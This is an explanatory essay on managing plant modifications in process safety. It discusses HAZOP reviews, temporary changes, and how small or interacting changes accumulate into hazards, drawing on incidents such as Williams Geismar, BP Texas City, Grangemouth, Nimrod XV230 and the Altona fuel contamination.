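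A HAZOP depends less on inspiration, because the team applies the guide words to the flow, pressure, temperature and so on in each section of the plant. For "no flow" in the propane pipe, the team considers that someone might shut the new valve while the pump is running, which would damage the pump. For "more pressure", it looks for every way the pressure in that section could rise, and should then identify the trapped liquid. The team records causes, consequences, safeguards and actions. For the trapped liquid, the action might be to fit a small relief valve between the two isolation valves.

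HSE advises companies to have written procedures for deciding what level of HAZOP a modification needs, if any. A competent person other than the HAZOP chairman should make this decision, taking account of the extent of the change, the worst accident it could cause, and any earlier HAZOP of the same equipment. But if that person sees the modification as only an ordinary valve, they will probably choose a checklist instead of a HAZOP.

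Whichever method the team uses, it will find hazards only in the part of the plant it studies. For a small change, that part is usually small because studying more of the plant takes much more staff time. If a plant has 80 sections and six people need two hours for each, a HAZOP of the whole plant takes 960 hours of staff time, compared with 24 hours for only the two sections next to the valve.

The boundary of the study limits what the team can find. If the team studies only the valve, it will ask whether the valve could leak or is made of the wrong steel. If it includes the 30 metres of pipe, it can find the trapped liquid. If it also includes the vessel, it may notice that a shut valve would stop operators from emptying the vessel in an emergency. Instead of studying the whole plant again, reviewers can list the flows, pressures and temperatures that the change could alter, and trace each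 one to the point where the change no longer affects it.

Even a team that does this well has to assume that the drawings are correct, that the safeguards listed in earlier studies are still there, and that no other change in progress affects the same equipment. At best, the team establishes that the valve is safe in the plant as the documents describe it. American law allows this limited review. An employer must complete a process hazard analysis before a new facility starts up. For a modified facility, under the eCFR, the change need only meet the requirements of paragraph (l), which do not include such an analysis.

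### From approval to closure

A manager with the right authority then signs the form or refuses to. Approval often comes with conditions, such as fitting the small relief valve, and someone has to check that they are met. When several people have already signed, the last person to sign may assume that one of them reviewed the change carefully.

Before start-up, the employer must inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects. The usual record is a signed attendance sheet. A crew on leave can miss the session, and a signature is weak evidence that someone will remember a new task, such as draining a pipe, a year later.

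A pre-startup safety review takes place after construction and before hazardous chemicals enter the equipment. Under American law, the reviewers must confirm that the construction matches the design, that adequate procedures are in place, that the change has met the management-of-change requirements in paragraph (l), and that operators have been trained. In practice, they check the new pipework against a marked-up drawing and fill in a checklist. They may well notice a missing relief valve if the approved design includes one, but if the designers never thought of it, the pipework will match the drawing and pass. The reviewers also work under pressure, because the plant is ready to run by then and each day's delay costs money.

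Engineers and records staff then correct the drawings, and supervisors correct the operating procedures. According to AIChE, companies sort these tasks into those they must finish before start-up and those that can wait, and track them all to completion. The tasks that can wait are the easiest to forget, because the plant runs well with an out-of-date drawing. But the next engineer to modify the pipe may start from a drawing that shows only one valve.

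Finally someone, often a safety coordinator, confirms that every action is complete and closes the file. The risk is that someone relies on a document without checking what it covers. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the CSB's report on Texas City, describes how a hazard analysis team asked in 1993 for a check on whether one unit's relief valves were large enough. In March 1994 an engineer read a contractor's study and wrongly concluded that it covered all the relief pipework, and the refinery closed the action. The contractor had left out the pipework from the distillation tower that overflowed in 2005.

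### Williams Geismar

Liquid trapped by isolation valves and heated caused a fatal explosion on 13 June 2013 at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. The plant makes ethylene and propylene. One of its distillation columns separates propylene from propane, and two heat exchangers called reboilers supplied the heat. In each, water at about 85°C flowed through tubes and boiled the propane in the steel shell around them.

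In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran together, with no valves between them and the column, so the relief valve on top of the column protected all three. Oily residue from the water gradually clogged the tubes, and staff had to stop the column to clean them. Williams worked out that one reboiler was enough, and in 2000 its managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including these two. Staff could then clean one reboiler while the other ran, but a reboiler with its valves shut no longer had an open path to the relief valve.

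The CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) shows that Williams installed the valves during a shutdown from 4 January to 20 February 2001 and carried out the pre-startup safety review on 1 February. Williams opened the change review on 2 March, ten days after the shutdown ended, and approved it on 6 April. The pre-startup review therefore could not have confirmed that the change had been properly reviewed, because the change review had not yet begun.

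The change form went to six departments, whose managers answered each question "yes", "no" or "n/a". They answered that the valves did not need car seals (devices that lock a valve open or shut), that no process hazard analysis was necessary, and that the existing operating procedures were adequate. The existing procedure was a general one for every reboiler on the site, last revised in 1996, and it assumed that the process fluid was in the tubes. In these reboilers the fluid was in the shell, so someone following the procedure could have heated a closed shell. On the pre-startup form, nobody answered the questions about hazard analysis, operator training or an open path to the relief valves, but management approved the form.

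The CSB criticised this as a "focus-on-the-new-equipment-only" approach. The managers had dealt with the valves' paperwork and inspection needs but had not considered how the valves affected the reboilers. The CSB also noted that American rules make employers consider a change's impact on safety, but do not explicitly require a review to identify and control the new hazards. That expectation came from industry guidance and Williams's own procedure.

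The CSB thought a formal hazard analysis during the change review would have been the best opportunity to find the problem. It might have been, but a team analysed this part of the plant in 2001, as part of the regular cycle. The team considered what would happen if the reboiler valves were shut when they should be open, and recorded the consequence as only a minor process upset. It also noticed that the drawings did not show the new valves.

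The next team, in 2006, did find the hazard and recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. The study leader wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at once, with their valves open, but one was always on standby with its valves shut. Staff sealed open a valve on the running reboiler only, without a change review or a pre-startup review, and Williams marked the action complete in January 2010. In 2008, an outside engineer studying the plant's relief valves had reported the same hazard and emailed a Williams engineer about it. Williams created no new action because it expected the 2006 recommendation to deal with the problem.

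The 2011 team relied on the tracking system, recorded that both reboilers had seals, and rated overpressure as "improbable". Nobody checked the valves. The team asked for the drawing to show the seals, and in 2012 the employee who updated it correctly noted that only the reboiler in service had one. That note contradicted the hazard analysis, but Williams closed the action.

By June 2013 Reboiler B had been on standby for 16 months, and propane had got into its shell, perhaps through a leaking valve. On the morning of the accident, a supervisor investigating a drop in the flow of hot water probably opened the water valves on Reboiler B. About three minutes later the shell burst at 674 pounds per square inch or more. Its maximum allowable pressure was 300. The supervisor and an operator died, and 167 people reported injuries.

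Williams has since fitted a relief valve on each shell, which would have been a better safeguard in 2006. According to industry figures cited by the CSB, a relief valve fails about one time in a hundred when needed, and a car seal about one time in ten. A relief valve is also harder to leave off half of the equipment by mistake.

Williams also changed how it reviews modifications. Before the accident, reviewers passed a green folder from desk to desk, and anyone with a question had to track down whoever had seen it before. Now they meet around a table. An employee told the CSB that one person's question often prompts another's and that the new process finds hazards better. This is plausible, but it is an insider's opinion, not a measurement. A meeting would also not have helped with the failures after 2006, when Williams already had a written description of the hazard.

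### Temporary and emergency changes

Some modifications, such as a clamp over a leaking joint or a hose around a broken pump, are meant to last only days or months. They need the same review as permanent ones, plus an expiry date. OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it. It also expects employers to use the change procedure again when the change ends, to make sure the equipment and procedures return to their original condition.

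Many companies keep a register of temporary changes and their expiry dates. When a change reaches its expiry date, the supervisor can remove it, make it permanent through a full review, or ask for an extension. An extension is usually the easiest option because removing a temporary clamp, for example, may mean shutting down the plant, and the clamp has held so far.

Suppose the clamp has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any month. If a manager first approves it for three months, the risk of failure in that time is about 0.3 per cent. If repeated extensions keep it in service for three years in total, the risk is about 3.5 per cent, even if the clamp never weakens. Nobody has decided to accept that higher risk, because each approval covers only the next three months. Real clamps also corrode, so the last extension is riskier than the first. A company can guard against this by limiting the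 number of extensions, requiring a more senior manager to sign each one, and making reviewers assess the total time in service.

Emergency changes are harder to review, because a full review can take weeks and a leak may need attention within the hour. The American rule contains no exception for them. Companies commonly use a shortened procedure: a shift supervisor and an on-call manager agree a fix by telephone, and others complete the review over the next few days. By then the modification is in place and apparently working, so reviewers may be reluctant to reject it. Olsen argues that one purpose of change review is to slow work down, and that a hurried review should still involve all the right reviewers. Limiting the emergency procedure to what is needed to make the plant safe also helps. Often the safest response is to shut the plant down, which requires no modification.

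### The trailers at Texas City

Temporary changes can include placing trailers on a site as well as altering pipework. During major maintenance, BP's Texas City refinery used trailers as offices for contractors and staff, and in 2004 it had 122 of them on site. For years it had put some in a convenient open space next to the isomerisation unit, which produced ingredients for high-octane petrol. In 2002 the refinery installed utility connections for trailers there and never removed the connections. The practice of putting temporary trailers in that space had become more or less permanent.

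BP's policy required a change review, including a hazard analysis, for any building it added between refinery-wide studies of building locations. On 27 September 2004, staff completed a change form for a double-width trailer, which they planned to remove at the end of April 2005. The review team held a what-if study and then filled in a checklist, where they correctly recorded that the trailer would be within 350 feet of a process unit. Because of that answer, they had to analyse the location using a workbook inherited from Amoco, the refinery's previous owner.

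Nobody on the team had been trained to use the workbook. According to the CSB, they instead attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout and measured the trailer's distance from a warehouse. The screening question worked, but the refinery had not given the team the skills to do what it required.

BP's management of change procedure prohibited it from starting a change until it had resolved every action from the hazard analysis. At its Texas City refinery, contractors moved into a newly placed trailer in November 2004. When a tower overflowed and the vapour exploded on 23 March 2005, two actions from the trailer's hazard analysis were still open and the unit's superintendent had never approved the change. All 15 people who died were in or around trailers.

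Enforcing the procedure would have kept the trailer empty that day, at least until someone closed the two actions and the superintendent signed. It is much less clear that completing the analysis would have led the refinery to move the trailer. The 350-foot rule required only further study, and the workbook underestimated how badly an explosion would injure people in a trailer. The isomerisation unit was also missing from the refinery's 2003 list of its 80 greatest accident risks. A competent team might well have followed the method correctly and still approved the location.

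The American Petroleum Institute, which writes many refinery standards, later produced a separate recommended practice for portable buildings. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that this practice bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. A ban is cruder than a case-by-case analysis, but it does not depend on a review team estimating the blast correctly.

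In January and February 2005 BP had placed nine more trailers in the same space without any change review. Users of the workbook were supposed to treat a cluster of trailers as a single building, because the risk depends partly on how many people are there. The refinery completed a form for only one trailer, so nobody assessed the number of people in all ten.

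## How separately acceptable changes add up to a hazard

Suppose BP had completed a change form for each of the ten trailers at Texas City. Each reviewer would have looked at a space where trailers already stood, and one more trailer would have added only a few people to those at risk. The reviewers might have approved all ten forms, even if they would have objected to a proposal to put ten trailers there at once.

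Risk can build up without a serious error in any single review. Small increases accumulate when each reviewer judges a change against a plant that earlier changes have already made riskier. Changes also interact, so two that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. A company can limit accumulation by keeping a running total of the added risk, but that total will not include interactions that nobody has identified.

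### Fixed and moving baselines

To judge whether a change makes a plant riskier, a reviewer can compare the changed plant with the plant as the previous change left it (a moving baseline) or with the plant as originally approved (a fixed baseline).

Suppose a company approves any change that raises the risk of a major accident by no more than 2 per cent over its current level. One such change multiplies the risk by 1.02, and *n* of them multiply it by 1.02 to the power *n*:

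| Changes approved | Risk compared with the original plant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.49 |
| 40 | 2.21 |

After 40 changes the risk has more than doubled, even though every reviewer has applied the rule correctly. Suppose the company also refuses any change that would take the risk more than 10 per cent above its original level. The first four changes bring the risk to 8.2 per cent above that level. The fifth would bring it to 10.4 per cent, so the company rejects that change, although it is no worse than the first. Its proposer can still get it approved by reducing risk elsewhere, which is much of the point of a cap. Regulators in some other industries set numerical limits of this kind.

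The calculation overstates the rise in risk if most changes use only part of their allowance. At an average of half a per cent each, 40 changes raise the risk by 22 per cent. A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes someone can measure a 2 per cent rise. If a plant can expect a major accident once in 10,000 years, a 2 per cent rise means once in about 9,800 years. No accident record could show the difference, and the estimate may be several times too high or too low. Hazard study teams often avoid false precision by sorting risks into bands, each ten times as high as the one below. A plant that started at the bottom of a band would need 117 successive rises of 2 per cent to reach the next one, and for each of the first 116 the reviewer could honestly record no change in band.

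For most plants, a percentage cap on total risk would be hard to apply literally. A fixed baseline is more practical for quantities that engineers can measure or calculate, such as the weight on a pipe support, the number of people in a building, or the greatest flow that a relief valve may have to pass. For example, a valve might be able to pass 100 tonnes an hour in a plant where the worst case was originally 80. If each change raises that flow by 2 per cent, the valve is still big enough after the eleventh change but too small after the twelfth. The risk from an undersized valve barely moves for eleven changes and then jumps, which an engineer who compares each new flow only with the previous one will miss.

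People also adopt moving baselines without using a formula. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) describes how this happened with the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The shuttle's designers intended nothing to fall off during launch. On Columbia's first flight, debris caused so much damage that engineers had to replace 300 tiles. Insulating foam kept breaking off the external tank on later flights, but each shuttle came home, and managers gradually came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights. A foam strike was ordinary compared with the last launch, even though the design allowed none.

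The baseline can't stay fixed for ever, because a company may have good reason to rebuild half a plant. Someone then has to study the new plant as a whole and approve it as the new baseline, so that a named person knowingly accepts the accumulated change instead of inheriting it through a series of separate approvals.

### Changes that are dangerous only together

Suppose a plant has a one in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year. Either of two changes alone would leave that chance the same, but both together would raise it to one in 100. Anyone who assesses each change separately and adds the results will find no increase in risk.

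In theory, even a reviewer using a moving baseline should catch this. If *a* is already in place, the review of *b* should compare the plant with *a* alone to the plant with both changes, where the risk is a hundred times higher. The reviewer misses the increase if the drawings omit *a*, if *a* falls outside the study's boundary, or if another team is reviewing *a* in the same week.

The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. Forty changes make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and no single review covers them all. Even a thorough reviewer of the fortieth change would consider only the 39 pairs that include it, and would have to trust that earlier reviewers had checked the other 741. If the hazard requires three changes, there are 9,880 possible combinations.

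Most of those pairs are unrelated, so the practical task is to find the related ones, and distance is a poor guide to which they are. Two pipes on the same support are linked even if they carry different fluids to different buildings, because one engineer may add weight to the support while another removes a brace.

Relief systems can link whole units, because many sites send gas from their relief valves through shared pipework to a flare, a tall burner. Suppose a flare system can take 100 tonnes an hour, and each of two units sends it at most 40 in a power failure. One project raises the first unit's maximum to 55, and a separate project does the same for the second. Each reviewer uses the old figure for the other unit, gets a total of 95, and approves the change. A power failure can now send the flare system 110 tonnes an hour, and the extra pressure in the shared pipework can stop the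 relief valves from passing their full flow.

A similar connection, though without the overload, appeared at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland on 29 May 2000. According to HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth Scotland* (2003), three electrical substations lost power and the refinery and chemical plants on the north side shut down. Operators then had to shut down some plants on the south side too, because the site could no longer supply enough steam for the flare to work properly.

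An operator's attention is another shared resource. A new alarm is usually an improvement, but if 40 changes each add two, 80 more alarms could sound in the same emergency. HSE found that operators at Grangemouth faced floods of alarms in two incidents that summer.

A change in equipment can also combine with a change in staffing to create a hazard. Gyenes (2020), in *Learning from creeping changes*, describes the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open on 6 March 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. On earlier ferries the captain could see from the bridge whether the doors were open, but the newer design hid them, so the captain depended on the crew to shut them. The ship's three crews and five sets of officers worked in varying combinations, with no consistent division of duties. The hidden doors and the changing crews would each have been less dangerous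 without the other.

Sorting changes by what they share can keep the number of pairs to check manageable. If 40 changes fall into ten separate groups of four, each sharing a support, a relief system or an operator, there are only 60 pairs to check within the groups. Real groups overlap, so the true number would be higher. The method also depends on someone first listing the right connections.

### The Grangemouth cracking unit

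Twelve days after the power failure, the refinery's catalytic cracker caught fire as operators were restarting it. This unit breaks the heaviest parts of crude oil into lighter products such as motor fuel, then separates them in a series of distillation columns. At about 3.15 am on 10 June, an operator began passing hot liquid from one column to the next through a 6-inch pipe, and a 3-inch branch on that pipe broke. The break was upstream of the first isolation valve, so nobody could stop the column from emptying. A few minutes later, vapour from the leak ignited. The workers nearby ran clear, and nobody was injured.

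HSE traced the branch's history back almost fifty years. The original designers specified a forged tee, a solid fitting, for the joint. Somebody, probably during construction in the 1950s, instead used a set-on tee, in which the branch is welded to the side of the main pipe. Insulation hid the joint, and nobody corrected the drawings.

The branch led to a system for pumping out the column, and that system's pipework helped to support the branch. Some time before the end of October 1986, the site took the system out of use and removed a valve below the branch. The remaining pipe, with two more valves on it, now hung from the weld.

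BP then made major modifications to the front end of the unit in 1996 and 1998. The unit ran badly afterwards, and operators had to keep restarting it. In the 11 weeks before the fire, they tried to restart it 19 times.

Each restart changes the temperature and pressure of the pipework, and repeated stress can crack metal that would withstand a steady load. Only seven of the 19 attempts got as far as starting up the back end, so the branch probably went through fewer than 19 of these cycles. Staff also recorded two incidents of vibration in this 6-inch pipe in 1998, and in March 1999 vibration broke an instrument connection on it. In May 2000 an operator noticed strong vibration twice more, but the information did not reach the engineers responsible for the pipework.

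The tee and the missing valve roughly correspond to *a* and *b* in the calculation. The set-on tee had lasted about thirty years with the pipework below it in place. Investigators' modelling showed that vibration would over-stress the joint once the valve was gone. The joint still lasted more than 13 years without the valve, which suggests that the failure also required the restarts and vibration. The physical evidence doesn't settle this. The Health and Safety Laboratory found fatigue cracks, but could not tell whether they had grown slowly over many years or quickly during recent start-ups, because fire had damaged the broken surfaces.

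It is hard to identify one review that should have caught all of this. Anyone assessing the valve's removal would have had a drawing that showed a forged tee, although looking at the hanging branch might have been enough to raise the question of support. The reviewers of the later projects were concerned with the other end of the unit. Restarting the unit 19 times is not something anyone would have submitted for review as a change. IChemE's *Grangemouth incident summary* recommends that change reviews take account of the abnormal conditions that unreliable equipment creates. Following that advice in 1998 would have required reviewers to predict that the modified unit would run badly, or someone to reopen the review when it did.

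BP's safety report on the unit, revised in 1997/98, concluded that its controls were adequate to prevent a major accident. HSE considered this partly unjustified even at the time. It found that by June 2000 the report did not reflect the "cumulative effects" of unreliability, start-ups, vibration and unsupported pipework. The mistaken tee also shows the risk of relying on a fixed baseline, since a reviewer who compared the unit with its original drawings would have been using drawings that never matched the plant as built.

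Gyenes presents the whole sequence as creeping change, an accumulation of small, gradual changes that no hazard study has assessed. The term fits the restarts and the vibration well, but it fits the valve's removal less well, because somebody did that deliberately and could have submitted the change for review.

### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 took on fuel from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* records that the crew reported a fire warning eleven minutes later. They made their last radio contact five minutes after that, and the aircraft exploded shortly afterwards, killing all 14 people on board.

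The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and published the findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary, which traces the fire to design flaws that manufacturers introduced at three stages:

| Approximate date | Modification | Contribution to the fire |
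|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Cross-feed duct, fitted by Hawker Siddeley | Hot ducting in a bay beside a fuel tank |
| 1979 | Supplementary conditioning pack (SCP), added by British Aerospace | More hot ducting, including the most probable point of ignition |
| 1989 | Permanent air-to-air refuelling system, fitted by British Aerospace | A way for fuel to overflow into the bay |

The cross-feed duct let the crew shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air from another engine, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). Such a duct can run safely for years if no fuel reaches it, and an overflow of fuel may do no harm if nothing ignites it.

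XV230 is a less pure example of interaction than this account suggests. Haddon-Cave regarded all three modifications as flawed, so they were not separately acceptable, even though people had accepted them. The sequence of events is also only probable, because most of the wreckage disappeared. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source of fuel was an overflow during refuelling, followed by a leaking pipe coupling. If the fuel came from a coupling, the aircraft could have caught fire even without the refuelling system.

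The Nimrod's refuelling system began as a wartime improvisation. On 13 April 1982, during the Falklands crisis, the Ministry of Defence asked how quickly a manufacturer could fit one to the aircraft. According to Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*, it took 17 days. In that time engineers tested how the aircraft handled with a refuelling probe, whether fuel transferred properly on the ground, and whether a Nimrod could connect to a tanker in the air. These tests were a sensible way to check that the system worked, but they were not designed to identify what overflowing fuel might touch.

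The RAF was generally short of time for formal assessment in 1982. According to an account published by Old Cranwellians, its normal procedures could not keep up with urgent requirements, so it made wide use of "Special Trial Fits" instead. These solved the immediate problem but left the longer-term one unsolved. British Aerospace fitted the permanent Nimrod system about seven years later, when there was no such emergency, and Haddon-Cave still found it flawed.

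Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so preparing one for the Nimrod meant considering the ducts and the fuel system as parts of one aircraft. BAE Systems did the first two phases and left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The risk of fire from the hot duct was in both groups. A Ministry of Defence team later classed that risk as "Tolerable". According to the summary that Parallel Project Training reprints, the review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230.

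Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the aircraft had changed in that time. Its permanent refuelling system was about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, so most of the 30-year record came from aircraft without it.

Risk was also accumulating. Goff and colleagues report that fuel leaks on Nimrods rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to around 40 a year, and that nobody analysed the trend. A steady rise of that size is about 6 per cent a year, or two extra leaks or fewer from one year to the next, which is well within what chance could produce. The rise from about ten leaks in 1983 to 40 is unmistakable, however. Comparing each year with a fixed baseline can therefore be useful even when the measurements are rough, because the gradual rise eventually becomes much larger than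 the random variation.

UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, an extract from the review, criticises managers for neglecting the trend in leaks and the history of duct failures. Together, the two records would have shown that fuel was escaping more often in an aircraft whose hot ducts sometimes failed, though either alone could have passed for a list of maintenance problems. A hot duct had burst on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004.

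### Contaminated fuel at Altona

On 21 December 1999 a Cessna lost power just after taking off from Moorabbin airport in Australia and landed safely on the grass beyond the runway. Mechanics found a sticky black substance in the carburettor, and the aviation regulator eventually grounded thousands of piston-engined aircraft. The fuel had come from Mobil's Altona refinery and had met its specification.

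Trish Kerin, director of the IChemE Safety Centre, discusses the case in *It all adds up…the impact of cumulative changes on safety and production* (2022). Most of the technical detail comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Systemic Investigation into Fuel Contamination* (2001).

Part of the refinery made aviation fuel by a reaction that needed acid. Some acid escaped downstream and could corrode a distillation tower, so in 1991 the refinery began injecting a chemical containing ethylene diamine to neutralise the acid. The refinery did not yet have a formal change procedure. Staff assumed that water drawn from the tower would carry away any excess chemical but never tested this.

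In late 1999, faulty pumps and a leak weakened an alkaline wash that helped to remove the acid, and water samples showed that more acid than usual was leaving the reactor. A contractor controlled corrosion by adjusting the dose of ethylene diamine according to the acidity of the water, so the dose went up. The same disturbances may have made it harder for the water to carry away the excess. A little of the chemical stayed in the fuel, where routine tests could not detect it, and reacted with copper and brass parts in aircraft to form the black deposit.

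The ATSB concluded that the refinery could have managed any one of the changes effectively, but had no effective process for identifying their cumulative effects. For example, the contractor was right to raise the dose in response to more acid, because its contract concerned corrosion, but somebody else was responsible for the fuel.

Kerin argues that cumulative changes are hard to track because their consequences may not be readily apparent, and that a Delta HAZOP might have helped. A Delta HAZOP team focuses on how a plant has changed since its last hazard study and considers those changes together. Kerin makes the argument cautiously, and it relies on hindsight from one case. The timing of a periodic study would have mattered a great deal, since one in 1998 would have come before the high doses of November and December 1999, and one in 2000 would have come too late. But the assumption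 about the water had gone untested since 1991, and a team could have questioned it at any time in those eight years.

### Changes that reduce risk

These calculations count only the changes that raise risk. Many modifications make a plant safer, such as the relief valves that Williams added to its reboilers after the Geismar explosion. If 20 changes each raise the risk by 2 per cent and 20 others each lower it by 2 per cent, the plant ends up very slightly safer. With 30 increases and 10 reductions, the risk rises by 48 per cent. Risk therefore does not necessarily rise as changes accumulate, and a company will learn little about its safety by counting changes without asking whether each one raises or lowers the risk.

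There are reasons to expect risk to drift upward in some plants. Corrosion and wear nearly always increase it, and they don't go through the approval process. Companies also make many changes to raise output or save money, with safety as a constraint rather than the aim. But reviewers reject or improve some of the riskier proposals, and hazard studies recommend safety improvements. The net effect will differ from plant to plant.

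A fall in a site's total risk can also hide a rise at one unit. Suppose a site has two units, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident every year. Changes halve the risk at the first unit and raise it by 40 per cent at the second. The site's combined risk falls by 5 per cent, but the people who work at the second unit are in more danger than before. Measures meant to offset a change can also stop working. An extra alarm reduces risk only while it works and someone has time to respond to it, whereas the change it was meant to offset may last for decades.

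The objection is weakest when changes interact, because a change made for safety can combine with another to create a hazard. The Altona refinery injected ethylene diamine to protect a tower from corrosion. *Process safety manage the only constant change* (Kerin, 2024) finds both deliberate and creeping change at Flixborough. Staff there sprayed water on small leaks, and the water eventually cracked the reactor. A reviewer who approved every safety improvement without further study would have approved both the injection and the spraying.

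## How accumulated and unreviewed changes are found

A change review begins when someone proposes a change. Changes such as corrosion, bad habits and staff retirements happen without being proposed, so a company has to look for them afterwards. British engineers began developing methods for this in the mid-2010s, largely because of what inspectors had found on ageing oil and gas platforms in the North Sea.

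### The offshore inspections

HSE's *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations* describes Key Programme 4 (KP4), in which the regulator inspected how well offshore companies were managing ageing equipment between 2011 and 2013. Energy Voice reported that the inspectors assessed 33 installations and that half of Britain's fixed North Sea platforms had reached or passed their design life.

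*Ageing assets and life extension* (2025), by Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, summarises the results together with those of an earlier British programme, KP3. An installation's age did not reliably predict its condition or how often it leaked. At the plants in poor condition, staff did not understand the state of their equipment, had inadequate plans for dealing with creeping change, and made too little use of trends in data to predict failures. Norwegian inspectors found similar problems between 2006 and 2009, and NOPSEMA's own inspectors have since found them in Australia. Creeping change therefore seems common, but it may not often end in disaster. Goff and colleagues, who worked at HSE's laboratory and helped to analyse the British inspections, thought its effects were relatively uncommon but rarely trivial.

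Most safety tests have only two results, pass or fail, which can hide a trend. Suppose a fire pump must start within 10 seconds, and in five annual tests it takes 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 seconds. A pass/fail record shows five passes, but a plot of the times shows that the pump will probably fail the test in three years.

Cooper and Brooker, lawyers who worked on the prosecution case over the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, wrote in *Offshore* that KP4's wording on trends and creeping change was remarkably similar to that of the Buncefield findings. A tank at the depot overflowed because its level gauge kept sticking and a safety cut-off switch did not work. A gauge that sticks repeatedly is easier to deal with than most creeping change, because each failure is obvious. The depot mended the gauge when it failed, but nobody used the series of failures to predict the next one.

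### Changes that nobody submits for review

Goff and colleagues sorted creeping changes into kinds, using the inspection results and workshops with offshore companies. The most familiar kind is ageing. One of their photographs shows a temporary refuge propped up on blocks because the steel under it had corroded so badly. Such a refuge is meant to protect a platform's workers from fire and gas for up to an hour. This one deteriorated gradually, so there was no particular day on which it became unsound. Workshop participants thought equipment was especially vulnerable where nobody had set a limit on acceptable corrosion, since an inspector then has no definite point at which to object.

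The fluids in a process can also change by themselves. As an oil field ages, its wells may produce more gas, water or sulphide. NOPSEMA warns that a fire protection system designed for oil may not be enough if there is more gas. Even a fall in pressure can slow the flow enough for solids to settle or liquid to stagnate in parts of the pipework.

Temporary repairs and the equipment used to make them may outlast their purpose. Another photograph in the 2015 paper shows a scaffolding pole directly in front of a nozzle meant to spray water on a pressure vessel during a fire. An expiry date, which helps with a clamp registered as a temporary change, does not help here because nobody thought of the pole as a change to the fire protection.

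Procedures drift when the official method is out of date or awkward. Experienced staff find a quicker way, new starters learn it from them, and eventually hardly anyone remembers that it breaks the rules. Primatech's *A Hidden Risk*, a note from an American process safety consultancy, describes the same drift in alarm settings, which staff raise little by little to avoid nuisance alarms. For example, if a tank fills by 1 per cent of its height a minute and an alarm sounds at 85 per cent, an operator has 15 minutes to prevent an overflow. Three increases of 2 percentage points leave only 9 minutes. If the operator needs 10 minutes to reach and close the valve, the alarm still works but sounds too late to prevent the overflow.

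People also get used to warnings. According to Goff and colleagues, the London Underground had about 800 small fires before the one at King's Cross station in 1987, which killed 31 people. Staff had come to see fires as inevitable, and no escalator fire had killed anyone before.

Skills disappear as people retire, companies replace contractors and owners sell installations. The workshops found that much of what the previous owner knew about the equipment could be lost in a sale. But newcomers often noticed deterioration that the existing staff had stopped seeing.

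The last kind involves paperwork meant to control risk. When a safeguard fails, an offshore company may write an operational risk assessment explaining why production can continue and what extra precautions it needs. Goff and colleagues found that companies sometimes used these assessments instead of making repairs, and that several could be in force at once, their combined effect hard to judge.

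Suppose three independent safeguards protect against the same accident, and each fails one time in ten when needed. All three fail together one time in 1,000. If the first is out of service, an assessor who assumes the other two are in service will put the chance of failure at one in 100. If the second is also out of service, its assessor may make the same assumption and get the same answer. Because neither assessor has the other's document, both can calculate correctly and still miss that only one safeguard is left, which makes the chance one in ten.

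### Revalidation

The oldest way to find these changes is to repeat the plant's hazard study. OSHA's process safety rule requires employers to update and revalidate each process hazard analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, says operators must also revise their safety cases at least every five years, and it expects each revision to reflect the events of the previous five years.

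If changes occur evenly over a five-year revalidation cycle, a hazard introduced by one of them stays in place for an average of two and a half years before a revalidation team could find it. If that team misses it, the next chance comes five years later, as happened at Williams Geismar between 2001 and 2006.

A company can revalidate a study by updating it or by redoing it. In an update, the team starts with the old study, lists what has changed since, and revises only the sections those changes affect. In a redo, the team works through every section again. For the 80-section plant in the earlier example, a redo takes 960 hours of staff time. If the recorded changes affect only 15 sections, an update takes 180 hours.

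The saving depends on the record of changes being complete. Suppose a plant made 200 changes in five years and 20 of them never went through change review. If the update team works only from the change files, it will miss those 20. It will also miss nearly a fifth of the possible interactions between pairs of changes, because 200 changes form 19,900 pairs and the 180 on file form only 16,110. The team will also carry forward the old findings for the 65 sections with no recorded change, even though corrosion or drifting procedures could have affected any of them.

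A redo doesn't depend on the list of changes, but the team still relies on drawings and procedures. If a valve isn't on a drawing, a team working only from that drawing will miss it. Primatech recommends walking round the plant to compare it with the documents, checking years of operating data for gradual drift, and asking operators about steps they take that aren't in the procedures. These checks would improve either kind of study.

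Repeated full studies also seem to find less each time. IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) quotes Paul Kenny of ExxonMobil, who wrote that once HAZOPs are well established on a unit, each new one uncovers far fewer risks above the lowest level. The decline could mean that earlier teams found most of the serious hazards, or that later teams are applying the same guide words to the same drawings and getting the same answers. Kenny's response was the Delta HAZOP, which concentrates on what has changed.

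### Delta HAZOP, step by step

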